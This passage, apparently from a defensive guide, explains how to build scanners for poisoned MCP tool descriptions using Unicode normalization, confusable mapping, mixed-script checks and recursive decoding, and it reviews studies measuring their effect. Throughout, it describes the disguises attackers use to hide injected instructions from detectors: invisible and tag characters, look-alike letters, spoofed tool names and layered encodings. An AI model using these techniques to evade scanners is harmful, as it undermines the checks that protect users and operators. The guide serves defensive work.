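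A scanner should also report some characters that aren't default-ignorable. Annotation characters separate a note from the text it belongs to, and the Unicode Consortium left them out of the default-ignorable group because hiding them could make a reader misunderstand the text. Private-use characters are also outside the group. An application may draw them as boxes or as icons from its own font, and a scanner can't determine which.

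Instead of a list of forbidden characters, a scanner can use a list of permitted ones. For an English description, the list could contain ASCII, common accented letters, typographic quotation marks and dashes, and the official emoji sequences. When Unicode adds characters, the scanner flags them until someone approves them, so an outdated list doesn't let them through unnoticed. Because this approach causes false alarms on legitimate text in other languages, it suits a registry that accepts only English metadata.

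### Legitimate uses of invisible characters

Letters in the Arabic script normally join. Persian writers use the non-joiner to separate parts of a word without leaving a space, for example after the prefix in the verb "mi-khāham" (I want). Deleting the non-joiner joins the letters and misspells the word.

In Indic scripts, the joiners control how consonants combine. After a consonant and a virama, the sign that removes the consonant's built-in vowel, a joiner is used to show a shortened form of the consonant, while a non-joiner keeps the virama visible. The Unicode Consortium expects search programs to ignore joiners in most text but warns that removing them indiscriminately from these scripts can erase distinctions that matter to readers.

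Emoji depend on the same characters. The woman technologist emoji is encoded as a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it displays as a separate woman and laptop. A variation selector determines whether some symbols appear in colour or in plain black. Tool authors put emoji in descriptions, so a scanner that flags every joiner would also flag harmless English text.

The scanner can remove all of this from the detection copy, because the detectors also read the raw text and nothing else uses the copy. For the forwarded text and the list of findings, the scanner should check the characters on either side of each invisible character, using Unicode's Script property, which records the writing system a letter belongs to. A non-joiner between two Persian letters is ordinary spelling, but between "t" and "i" it mainly prevents a ligature, which hardly any tool description needs.

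*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes that version 18.0 of the Unicode standard define a default-ignorable character as "misplaced" when it is in a position where it can't reasonably have a function. The proposal, written by Unicode experts, responds to outside specifications that planned to hide metadata in variation selectors. Examples of misplaced characters include a tag character outside a valid flag emoji, a variation selector after a line break, a Hangul filler with no Korean text beside it and two identical joiners in a row. Programs should show such characters as a missing glyph, the box that stands for an undrawable character, instead of silently ignoring them. The change is meant to make attacks such as prompt injection harder.

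Freytag and colleagues wrote the rule for text in all languages, so it has to be lenient. A single zero-width space or a direction control inside an English word doesn't count as misplaced. A variation selector after an ordinary letter also stays invisible, even if the pair is on no official list, because a future version might assign it a meaning. A scanner of English metadata can be stricter and report any selector whose pair is unlisted.

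Put together, the checks for one text field look roughly like this:

```
inspect(text):
    for each character c in text:
        if c is default-ignorable, format, private-use or unassigned:
            if c is part of a listed emoji sequence:      keep it
            else if the script of its neighbours uses c:  keep it
            else: record c, its position and its kind

    detection copy = NFKC_Casefold(text)
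    forwarded copy = NFC(text without the recorded characters)
```

The scanner should repeat the inspection on the forwarded copy, because removing a character changes which characters are adjacent. Many direction controls come in pairs, one to open a stretch of text and one to close it. A cleaner should remove both or neither, because removing only one can disturb the layout of everything after it.

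### Stripping, rejecting or flagging

Stripping invisible characters keeps the tool available and the hidden text away from the model, but the server's other tools also stay in use unless the operator acts on the finding. Rejecting the tool is the safest response to a real attack, but it also blocks tools from honest authors whose text contains a stray byte order mark, which can be left by an editor or by a program that joins two files. Flagging leaves the decision to a person, so it works best for rare findings.

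For English-language metadata, the kind of character can decide between the three. The following defaults are a judgement and not the result of a measurement:

| Finding | Likely honest cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Single byte order mark or soft hyphen | careless copying or joining of files | strip and record |
| Joiner or selector in a listed emoji | the emoji itself | keep |
| Zero-width character between Latin letters | text copied from a web page | strip and flag |
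| Direction control with no Arabic or Hebrew nearby | text copied from a mixed document | flag |
| Private-use or unassigned character | icon font, or newer Unicode version | flag |
| Tag character outside a flag emoji | hardly any | reject |
| Several variation selectors in a row | hardly any | reject |
| Any invisible character in a tool or parameter name | hardly any | reject |

The strict rows should cause few false alarms, because English prose doesn't need those characters. The middle rows are less certain, since copied text can contain many stray invisible characters. Before turning on any rule that rejects tools, an operator can run it over the descriptions already in use, then count and read the matches. If a kind of character appears in dozens of long-established tools, flagging or stripping it makes more sense than blocking all of those tools.

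## Look-alike characters and confusable mapping

A description can still contain look-alike letters from other alphabets after a scanner has normalized it and deleted its invisible characters. Unicode uses the term "confusables" for characters that people could mistake for one another. A scanner can map confusables to a common form or look for words that mix alphabets.

### Why a Cyrillic а survives NFKC

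NFKC doesn't convert the Cyrillic а to the Latin a because the Unicode database doesn't list it as a variant of the Latin letter. Codepoints, an online reference for Unicode characters, gives its decomposition type as "none". The two letters look alike but belong to different alphabets. Merging look-alike letters everywhere would damage real text. For example, the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, would become the English word "cop".

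The Unicode Consortium publishes a separate list, based on appearance, in confusables.txt. According to its *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2026), volunteers and font-comparison programs supplied candidate pairs, and the editors removed those that always looked different at common sizes. The list does not grade resemblance, and if A resembles B and B resembles C, it counts A and C as alike too, even where few readers would confuse them.

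### The skeleton procedure

The data file gives many characters a prototype, which is the character or short sequence that stands for everything of that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of œ is the two letters oe. A character without an entry is its own prototype. A program turns a string into its skeleton in four steps:

1. Decompose the string with NFD.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
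3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again, because the prototypes may themselves need decomposing.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Here is the procedure on the word "times", written with a Cyrillic е and with a zero-width space (shown as a dot) after the i:

| Step | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | ti·mеs | |
| Decompose | ti·mеs | nothing, since no letter has an accent |
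| Delete ignorable characters | timеs | the zero-width space is gone |
| Replace with prototypes | tirnes | Cyrillic е became e, and m became rn |
| Decompose again | tirnes | nothing |

The ordinary word "times" has the same skeleton, so the program reports the two as confusable.

The full standard also first puts the characters in the order a screen would display them, which matters for Arabic and Hebrew. A scanner that searches descriptions should skip this step, because the model reads the characters in their stored order.

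Libraries don't always implement every step. The Rust function in codebrowser.dev's *confusable detection.rs* decomposes the string, substitutes prototypes and decomposes again, but does not delete ignorable characters, so the disguised "times" above would keep its zero-width space and not match the plain word. A developer can test a library for this with one such string.

The mapping is also limited because it gives each character only one prototype, although some resemble two. Chromium, the open-source browser project, handles one such character by calculating the skeleton of a web address twice, once mapping the character to i and once to l.

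### Skeletons are for comparing strings

The confusables table changes ordinary Latin letters as well as letters from other scripts. It maps m to rn because the two look alike and the data file can only map from a single character. In *Issue with the json file?*, michaelbutler suspected a bug because a file of confusables listed only "rn" for m. The digit 1 and the capital I both become l. The mapped text isn't fit for display, and the Unicode Consortium says that programs "should definitely not" use it to normalize identifiers.

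A rule that searches for "important" will never match a skeleton, even if the author wrote the word plainly, because the word's skeleton is "irnportant". As with NFKC_Casefold, the scanner has to convert its keywords too, using the same version of the data. With a capital I, "Important" becomes "lrnportant", so one keyword needs several skeletons. Lowercasing the text first would avoid that problem but miss other look-alikes, because the Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B, while its lowercase form, в, doesn't look like b.

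Many rules are patterns rather than words, and a program can't simply run a pattern through the skeleton function. For example, `[1-9]`, which matches any digit from 1 to 9, would become `[l-9]`, which is not a valid range.

A classifier should not take skeletons as input. It was trained on ordinary sentences, and the skeleton mapping alters nearly every English sentence because it rewrites m, 1 and capital I. Harmless and malicious descriptions alike would contain unfamiliar fragments, so the classifier's scores would probably lose much of their meaning. A model judge could decipher most of the words, but it would read them more reliably in a copy that leaves English unchanged.

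### Tables that map only into Latin

A scanner can make such a copy with a one-way table that maps letters from other alphabets to Latin ones. Shill and Nandi (2026) made one by hand in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a study of programs that detect AI-written text. Its 47 entries, 26 of them Cyrillic and 19 Greek, map to 34 Latin letters. They compared it with the 1,861 entries in the Unicode list that map to ASCII characters, using two collections of documents with look-alike substitutions.

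| Measure | Collection | 47 entries | 1,861 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters turned back | RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substituted characters turned back | DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Undisguised documents altered | RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Undisguised documents altered | DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Shill and Nandi built the small table around the substitutions in RAID, which explains why it did so well there but missed more than a third of the substitutions in DetectRL. Even for RAID it was incomplete, because it included the Greek capital that looks like I but not the Cyrillic one. The large list evidently did not change plain letters, since a rule that changed every m would have altered nearly all the documents. It still altered more than five times as many undisguised RAID documents as the small table did, and it increased false alarms for four of the nine detectors.

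These results on a fixed collection favour the small table, but many scanners are open source, so an attacker who writes tool descriptions can read the table and choose a letter that isn't in it. A table generated from the Unicode list leaves fewer gaps. Docs.rs' *disarm 0.10.0* documents a software library whose build script generates such a table, with about 2,063 entries mapping other scripts to Latin. Updating the table for a new version of the Unicode data then only requires rerunning the script.

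The Unicode list also has gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the developer paultendo compared images of characters and found hundreds of resemblances missing from the list. Of the 793 characters, 377 resemble l, i or j, since a single upright stroke occurs in so many scripts. Some of these characters are so rare that few devices have a font for them, which makes them less useful for deceiving a person, but they still break a keyword match.

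The extra alterations from a large generated table do little harm in a scanner as long as the mapped text is only one of several views and never goes to the agent. The large table therefore suits the rule detectors, while the small table suits a classifier, whose scores can shift when harmless text is altered.

### Where the table and NFKC disagree

The long s, ſ, is an old form of the letter s that printers used in the 18th century. In confusables.txt its prototype is f, which it resembles. NFKC turns it into s, because Unicode classes it as a compatibility version of that letter, as Codepoints' *U+017F Latin Small Letter Long S* records. A short Python test shows the difference:

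```python
import unicodedata

word = "te\u017ft"                      # "test" with a long s
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", word)     # 'test'
unicodedata.normalize("NFD", word)      # 'teſt': the long s is still there
```

The skeleton procedure uses NFD, which leaves the long s in "teſt" unchanged. The confusables table then maps it to "f", so the skeleton is "teft". A scanner that ran NFKC first would get "test".

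*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, lists the characters in the Unicode 16.0 data that the confusables table and NFKC map differently, including the long s. Sixteen are styled forms of the capital I, which the table maps to l and NFKC maps to I. The table also maps seven styled zeros to the letter o and seven styled ones to l, while NFKC maps them to the digits 0 and 1. Both mappings are valid, because the table records what a character looks like and NFKC records which character it is a variant of. NFKC is better for a scanner in these cases, because a capable model will probably read a styled 1 as a 1.

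Paultendo advises running NFKC first, so that the 31 entries never apply, and dropping from the table every entry NFKC already handles. This cuts the table from about 6,565 entries to 613, eight of which paultendo added for small capitals.

Running NFKC first can make the table miss some look-alikes, a problem this advice doesn't address. The Greek lunate sigma, ϲ, looks like a Latin c, and the table maps it to c. But NFKC turns it into ς, the ordinary Greek sigma at the end of a word, so a table applied afterwards misses it. Applying the table first misses other characters. A small table, like the one with 47 entries, doesn't include the mathematical bold alpha, but NFKC turns that character into a plain α, which the table maps to a.

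Shill and Nandi ran their table before NFKC. So did Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, another detector of AI-written text, although they used a related normalization and included full-width and styled Latin letters in the table itself. A scanner can avoid choosing by running the table twice:

```
lookalike_view(text):
    x = text without invisible characters
    x = map_to_latin(x)        # table without the 31 conflicting entries
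    x = NFKC(x)
    x = map_to_latin(x)        # catches letters that NFKC has just uncovered
    return NFKC_Casefold(x)    # lowercase last, so Cyrillic В becomes B, then b
```

The canonicalization program outlined earlier maps the raw view and the cleaned view separately. It handles a word that contains either a lunate sigma or a bold alpha but misses one that contains both.

### Checking for mixed scripts

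Without a table of look-alikes, a scanner can still detect words that mix alphabets. Unicode records one or more scripts for each character, and a string is mixed-script if its characters have no script in common. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script, so "tide2" passes. "Сirсlе", which has three Cyrillic letters, fails because its Latin and Cyrillic letters share no script.

A mixed-script check takes less computation than mapping look-alike characters. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, a proposal about names in program code, states that a skeleton check needs a decomposition lookup and three table lookups per name, while a mixed-script check needs a single lookup in most cases. The mixed-script check also catches letters from other scripts that are missing from the look-alike table.

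A mixed-script check misses a word written entirely in one foreign alphabet. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which an author can spell with five Cyrillic letters. The check also misses styled mathematical letters, which Unicode assigns to all scripts, and the digit 1 in place of an l.

Checking a whole description for mixed scripts causes false alarms on legitimate multilingual text. It would flag "Lists tides at Владивосток", for example, because the place name is in Cyrillic and the rest is in Latin script. Checking one word at a time removes most of these alarms, but some words legitimately mix scripts. An electronics tool may take a value in kΩ, which has a Latin k and a Greek omega. A measuring tool may report in µm, which passes the check before NFKC normalization but fails it afterwards. Unicode treats the micro sign as common to all scripts, but NFKC replaces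 it with the Greek letter mu. A scanner should run the check on the raw text and exempt a short list of units.

Japanese needs an exception as well, because writers combine three scripts, often add Latin product names, and don't put spaces between words. The Consortium's definition treats the three Japanese scripts as one writing system. The Consortium also defines a "Moderately Restrictive" level for identifiers, which permits Latin with any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek. That rule is also reasonable for single words in descriptions, since most dangerous look-alikes come from those two alphabets.

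Whether a scanner should flag a word written entirely in Cyrillic depends on the surrounding text. The Unicode Consortium warns that testing whether a word could pass for one in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. "сор" is an ordinary word in a Russian description, but a scanner should flag a lone Cyrillic word that maps to an English one if the rest of the description is in English.

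The mixed-script check flags a suspicious word but doesn't recover the readable word, so the rules can't match it. Mapping recovers readable text, but the scanner gives no warning if no rule covers that text. Both take little enough compute that a scanner can run them together.

### Tool names

Tool names allow a much simpler approach. The MCP specification's limits on their length and characters are only a recommendation, so a server can send a name that breaks them, and the scanner or client has to enforce them:

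```python
import re

NAME = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9_.-]{1,128}")
bool(NAME.fullmatch("get_tide_times"))          # True
bool(NAME.fullmatch("get_t\u0456de_times"))     # False: Ukrainian i
```

The pattern lists the letters explicitly because Python's shorthand for a word character, `\w`, also matches Cyrillic letters and would accept the second name.

An allow-list like this excludes every foreign look-alike, including those that no table contains. It works for names because they are identifiers, and an author whose first choice is rejected can easily pick another. A description has to explain the tool, often in the author's own language, and even an English one may need °C, € or "São Paulo". A list broad enough for Russian prose would readmit Cyrillic look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium recommends restricting characters in identifiers but not in general text.

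Plain letters can still look alike. A malicious server could offer `get_tirnes` next to a trusted server's `get_times`, and both names would pass the allow-list. Comparing the names' skeletons, which is what skeletons were designed for, catches the match. A patch for the GCC compiler, described in *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, calculates the skeleton of each new name in a program and warns if a different name already has it. A client connected to several servers can do the same with tool names, and show the person both names and the servers they come from.

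This comparison should cause few false alarms, though a legitimate pair such as `page_1` and `page_l` would trigger it. A client that stores skeletons has to recalculate them whenever it updates its Unicode data, because the Unicode Consortium doesn't guarantee that they stay the same between versions.

An operator can apply the same allow-list to parameter names. Some authors name parameters in their own language, so these names will violate the list more often, and flagging a violation is better than rejecting the tool.

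## How much character cleaning restores detection

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of character cleaning on tool descriptions. Such a test would run the same scanner, with and without cleaning, over disguised copies of both poisoned and harmless descriptions. The nearest evidence comes from other systems, mostly programs that detect AI-written text. In those experiments, cleaning recovered most of the detection lost to disguises the cleaner covered, and little or none of what was lost to others.

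### Tests on agent tools

Rashidi came closest, with a keyword filter that applied NFKC to real MCP metadata before searching it. The filter flags a text only if it contains both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". It caught four of the eight poisoning techniques and flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions.

Rashidi did not run the filter without NFKC, but it would almost certainly have caught the same four of the eight techniques, because all eight used plain Latin letters or tag characters, and NFKC changes neither. Of the four techniques it missed, one put the instruction in a parameter's description, one put it in a default value, one gave the tool the name of a trusted tool, and one used tag characters. A cleaner that turned tag characters back into letters could have raised the number caught from four to five.

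*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* reports low recall for Cisco's rules on 1,907 sessions with a tool manifest. It attributes this to reworded instructions and to changes made only in server code, so character cleaning could recover even less in these sessions.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tests an input scanner for AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. It lists the disguises that the scanner catches, including Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters and full-width letters. It gives only a yes or no for each, so it doesn't show recall or how much any cleaning step helps. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) compares matching on raw text with matching on normalized and decoded copies, but it searches for data that tools leak while they run.

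### Disguised text before and after cleaning

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Like a scanner's classifier, they score the text and compare the score with a threshold. But they respond to style rather than instructions, and developers usually test them on texts much longer than a tool description. Experiments on these detectors show how much disguised characters change the scores and how much cleaning restores them, but not how many poisoned descriptions a scanner would catch.

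Shill and Nandi tested nine of these detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of undisguised human texts, then disguised both human and machine texts. Their cleaner deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using the 47-entry table and applied NFKC. They measured how well it restored the text by comparing three-character sequences with those of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

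| Change to the text | Similarity before cleaning | Similarity after cleaning | Detection after cleaning, relative to undisguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 | 86–104% |
| Extra spaces | 0.930 | 0.929 | 0–92% |

The ranges cover the nine detectors. Each step repaired only the kind of change it targets. None of the three steps removes extra spaces, and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa still found no machine text in the documents with added spaces. Adding a fourth step that reduced each run of spaces to one brought all nine detectors back to between 90% and 100%, but slightly increased false alarms for one of them. When about a fifth of the words were replaced with synonyms, cleaning left the similarity to the source practically unchanged, at 0.69.

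A detector that recovers 100% is only as good as it was on undisguised text. RADAR, another trained classifier, found 24% of the machine-written texts before they were disguised, so full recovery brought it back to 24%. When Shill and Nandi cut the documents to 50 words, RADAR also flagged 61% of the human-written ones, and tool descriptions can be even shorter, such as the tide tool's, which has five words.

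Some disguises also caused false alarms. One detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Zero-width characters raised its recall on machine text from 21% to 95%, but it also flagged 98% of human texts containing the same characters. Cleaning brought that false-positive rate back to 1%. Harmless tool descriptions can also contain stray invisible characters, so scanner tests should include disguised versions of both harmless and poisoned descriptions.

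In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) used a stricter threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human texts. They tested Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions of the same text, on 600 machine-written texts from the RAID collection. The texts were in twelve groups of about 50, one unedited and eleven each edited in a different way. The cleaner replaced 37 look-alike characters and some typographic punctuation, applied NFKC normalization and deleted format characters.

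| Group of texts | Recall without cleaning | Recall with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| Paraphrased | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Synonyms | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Detection rates in the cleaned groups stayed below the unedited group's 75.5%. The groups contained different texts, about 50 each, so part of the gap may be chance. Cleaning added no false alarms, as the detector flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both with and without it.

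Cui and colleagues traced the losses to the tokenizer, which splits disguised words into fragments. Cleaning cut the average length of texts with look-alike letters from 489 tokens to 327, and of texts with zero-width spaces from 506 to 279. The detector's language models assign the fragments low probabilities, which the detector treats as a sign of human writing.

Cleaning had no effect on recall in the other ten groups, which included misspelled and paraphrased texts. A misspelling consists of ordinary letters, so a character cleaner has nothing to remove. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with robots that follow written commands. Small changes to a command, such as turning "stove" into "staove", could make a robot carry out a different task. They concluded that a defence has to restore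 the intended command, because surface clean-up is not enough. A spelling corrector might restore the intended text in a scanner's detection copy, but it would also wrongly change parameter and product names.

Cui and colleagues detected some of the remaining texts by adding another detector rather than improving the cleaning. This detector is a small trained model that uses statistics from the same two language models. It raised overall recall by 5 points, with the largest gains, about 10 points each, on paraphrased, misspelled and alternatively spelled texts.

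### Cleaning at use and cleaning the training data

A developer can clean the texts used to train a classifier, the texts it later scans, or both. To compare these options, Mady and colleagues trained one version of DeBERTa-ConPara, their detector of AI-written text, on raw text and another on cleaned text. They ran each on raw and cleaned versions of RAID's hidden test set of 672,000 texts. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

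| | Raw text at use | Cleaned text at use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Trained on cleaned text | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Cleaning text at use helped both models, but cleaning the training data hurt in both columns. RAID contains each article in several edited versions, and cleaning turned three kinds of edit (look-alike characters, zero-width spaces and extra spaces) back into exact copies of the original. The developers then discarded the duplicates, which left 1,223 distinct texts in a sample of 1,892 rows. The model trained on the cleaned collection therefore had no examples of disguised text to learn from and less data overall, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

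Cleaning improved detection only for look-alikes and zero-width spaces. On raw text, the model trained on cleaned data found 11.05% of the texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues compare these figures with 96.98% for both disguises in their best configuration, but that configuration differs in its training data as well as in its cleaning at use. The model trained on raw data already found 85.78% and 73.80% without cleaning, and cleaning at use added 11 and 23 points.

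Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since three runs of one configuration with different random seeds varied by more than 10 points. However, both effects kept the same direction when Mady and colleagues repeated the comparison with extra hand-made features in the models. Cleaning the text when the models were used made almost no difference on two other English collections, which had no disguised characters.

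Among the systems with published before-and-after results, this one is the most similar in design to a scanner's trained classifier, although it does a different job. The lesson that probably carries over is to leave disguised examples uncleaned in the training data and clean the text at scan time. A classifier trained this way can also get some use out of a description's raw text, whereas one that had never seen disguised text would get almost none.

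Leaving the training data raw helps only if it contains disguised examples. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) describes classifiers trained on actual tool descriptions, with minimal preprocessing so that the data would resemble what a live server sends. The harmless examples were English descriptions from trusted developers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and from well-known repositories, so they presumably contain few odd characters. A developer could add disguised copies of both the harmless and the malicious examples. Disguising only the malicious ones would teach the classifier to treat every stray invisible character as an attack.

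### Disguises the cleaner's author did not expect

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which disguises the cleaner would face. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tried to measure what happens when researchers don't know this. In their November study, they attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and a list of named options and gives each option a probability in one pass. A scanner could use such a model to choose between "harmless" and "malicious", but they tested it on other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a message. They applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 texts written by a language model.

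The researchers divided the attacks into families and wrote a narrow cleaner after looking at only four, reserving the rest. This cleaner removed zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, collapsed repeated words and deleted sentences that matched known attack phrases. They recorded a hash of its code before producing any results on the reserved families, which showed that nobody had changed the code afterwards. A broader cleaner also applied NFKC normalization, removed all format characters and variation selectors, and handled Greek look-alikes. They wrote it before seeing results too, but they knew the full list of attack families, so they treat its scores as an upper bound.

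The table shows results for a fine-tuned version of Laya. The first row gives the share of correct answers lost, and most of the other rows give the share of texts on which the attacker's chosen option won.

| Reserved attacks | No cleaner | Narrow cleaner | Broad cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unfamiliar Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Injected sentences in new wording | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
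| Injected sentences with disguised key words | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Floods of extra text | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The model classified 87.1% of unedited texts correctly with either cleaner and with none. The broad cleaner removed nearly all the damage from the Unicode tricks, while the narrow one left about two thirds of it, mainly because it covered fewer kinds of character.

Khan and P added 761 attacked examples to the training data, including some with character noise, but this reduced the loss from unfamiliar Unicode tricks by only about 3 points. Training on raw data helped Mady and colleagues much more, but their dataset had over a million rows and contained the same kinds of disguise as the test.

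Averages can also hide a weakness. Khan and P simulated an attacker who tries 34 attack strings on each text and keeps the one that works. The strings were injected sentences, edited option descriptions and decoy options, so the experiment did not test character tricks.

| Defence | Average string succeeds | Best of 34 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Narrow cleaner | 18% | 84% |
| Broad cleaner | 13% | 54% |

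The narrow cleaner cut the success rate of an average string by about a fifth, but it made almost no difference against an attacker who could choose the string. The simulation assumes that this attacker finds the best of the 34 strings for every text, so it gives an upper limit for someone restricted to those strings. An attacker who composed new strings could do better.

An average detection loss of 1.5% over twelve Unicode disguises could mean that each one lowers detection by 1.5%, or that one lowers it by 18% and the other eleven have no effect. An attacker can install an open-source scanner, privately test variants of a poisoned tool description, and use whichever one works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

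### Time, and disguises inside code

Guo and Wei tested character cleaning in a system that answers questions from web pages. They measured how often a language model obeyed an instruction hidden in a page, not scanner recall. Applying NFKC and removing control characters reduced the success rate of instructions hidden with zero-width characters from 23.2% to 7.8%.

Character cleaning lowered the average over all five hiding methods only from 24.9% to 21.3%, because four of them used web page markup, such as hidden text and image descriptions. Cleaning the markup instead lowered the average to 13.1% but had no effect on zero-width characters. Combining both steps with a rule that the model must cite its sources lowered it to 4.7%.

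The character cleaning added about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. Cui and colleagues measured 0.8 milliseconds for theirs. Both delays are negligible next to a call to a model judge, and a scanner usually reads a description far less often than the agent does.

Of the attacks that still succeeded after Guo and Wei's defences, 31% had zero-width or look-alike characters inside blocks of code. Guo and Wei explain that normalization can miss such characters when code formatting preserves them. This matters for tool descriptions, which often include sample commands or queries. A changed character can break code, so programmers have good reason to leave it alone in the text they forward, but the detection copy doesn't need that protection. When Cui and colleagues exempted web addresses, code and numbers from their cleaner, neither recall nor false alarms changed.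 A scanner should therefore clean code samples in the detection copy like any other text.

On a separate set of 2,350 real web pages, Guo and Wei compared fixed attack texts with texts adapted to the defences. The adapted texts raised the attack success rate from 19.1% to 22.2% with character cleaning alone, and from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence.

### The coverage problem

How much cleaning adds to a detector's overall recall depends on how many malicious items use a disguise that the cleaner covers. If that share is d, and cleaning raises recall on those items from r₀ to r₁, then

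gain in recall = d × (r₁ − r₀)

In the NormDetect experiment, two of the twelve groups had disguised characters, so d was about one sixth. Cleaning raised recall on those two groups from about 3% to 59%. The formula gives an overall gain of roughly 9 points, and overall recall rose from 41.3% to 50.5%.

For tool descriptions, d is unknown. If 5% of poisoned descriptions used a disguise the cleaner covers and the detector behaved like Binoculars, cleaning would add less than 3 points. It would still be useful because it forces attackers to find a character the cleaner misses or reword the instruction. Otherwise, any attacker could evade a keyword rule with the simplest disguise, and more of them would do so once they noticed that it worked.

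The gain from cleaning depends more on the cleaner's design for some disguises than for others. Zero-width spaces are the easiest case because nearly every cleaner removes them, and detection recovered fully or almost fully in several experiments. Recovery is less certain for other invisible characters, because a cleaner that works from a short list misses some of them.

Coverage matters most for look-alike characters, because every table of them has gaps. In the DetectRL collection, the 47-entry table missed many substitutions, but even a complete table would not have fully restored detection, because the look-alike attack there also changed words. After cleaning, the nine detectors recovered between 16% and 91% of their normal recall on that collection. Extra spaces need a separate cleaning step, which is simple to write but easy to forget. A character cleaner does not help with misspellings,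 synonyms or paraphrases, however complete its coverage.

A developer can estimate the coverage of a scanner's cleaner by running disguised descriptions, both poisoned and harmless, through the scanner with cleaning on and off, and recording recall and the false-positive rate for each kind of disguise. The test strings should come from a source other than the cleaner's own tables, such as the Unicode data files or a colleague who hasn't seen the code. The developer should report the result for the worst disguise beside the average. If the cleaner misses a disguise, the scanner can still report the unfamiliar characters.

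## Recursive decoding of Base64, URL and other encodings

A character cleaner does nothing to encoded text, because most encodings use ordinary letters and digits. For example, NFKC leaves `VGlkZXMgYXQgRG92ZXI=`, which is Base64 for "Tides at Dover", unchanged. The scanner has to recognise the encoding, decode the string and scan the result. An author can encode text more than once, so the scanner has to repeat these steps until there is nothing left to decode.

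### Common encodings

| Encoding | "tide" in this form | What a scanner can look for |
|---|---|---|
| URL encoding | `%74ide` | a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits |
| HTML entity | `&#116;ide` | an ampersand, a code and a semicolon |
| Backslash escape | `\u0074ide` | a backslash, a u and four hexadecimal digits |
| Hexadecimal | `74696465` | an even number of digits and letters from a to f |
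| Base64 | `dGlkZQ==` | a run of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes |

URL encoding, HTML entities and backslash escapes have visible markers that rarely appear in ordinary prose, so a scanner can decode them wherever they occur. JSON also uses backslash escapes. The scanner should read each field after a JSON parser has resolved them, because the model also receives the parsed text. Any escape that remains is an extra layer that the description's author added.

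Hexadecimal and Base64 text has no reliable marker showing that it is encoded. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, and the equals signs at the end only pad the last group, so they are not always present. The scanner has to guess which passages to decode and then check whether the result makes sense.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman report that their scanner of shop listings, without a decoder, caught HTML entities and several character disguises but missed instructions in Base64 and URL encoding. It only partly caught identifiers that an attacker had split across fields. They did not test combined encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64 or text URL-encoded twice. For those they recommend applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and rescanning at each level.

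*MCP-SandboxScan* has a similar yes-or-no table for secrets that tools leak in their output. Searching the raw output missed secrets encoded in hexadecimal, Base64 and ROT13 (a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places), but searching decoded copies found all three. This search is easier than a description scanner's because the program already has the exact secret to search for.

### The decoding loop

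The canonicalization program outlined earlier has a single line for decoded passages. In full, that step looks roughly like this:

```
decode_all(text):
    current = clean(text)
    views   = [current]
    repeat up to 5 times:
        previous = current
        for each passage in current that looks encoded:
            data = decode(passage)
            if data is in a compressed format:
                data = decompress(data), stopping at the size limit
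            if data is readable text:
                add clean(data) to views
                put data in place of the passage in current
            else if the passage looks random:
                report "unreadable block"
        current = clean(current)
        if current == previous: return views     # nothing changed: fixed point
        add current to views
    report "still changing after 5 rounds"
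    return views
```

The loop cleans the text before decoding because an invisible character inside a Base64 passage can make the decoder fail. It cleans again afterwards because the decoded text may contain look-alike or invisible characters. The detectors then scan every view of the text, including each decoded passage on its own, where surrounding harmless text can't lower a classifier's score, and in its original position, where it may complete a sentence.

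A string with two layers of Base64 goes through the loop as follows:

| Round | Text at the end of the round |
|---|---|
| Start | `Vkdsa1pYTWdZWFFnUkc5MlpYST0=` |
| 1 | `VGlkZXMgYXQgRG92ZXI=` |
| 2 | Tides at Dover |
| 3 | Tides at Dover (no change, so the loop stops) |

A scanner that decodes only once would give its detectors the text from round 1, which their rules can't match any better than the original.

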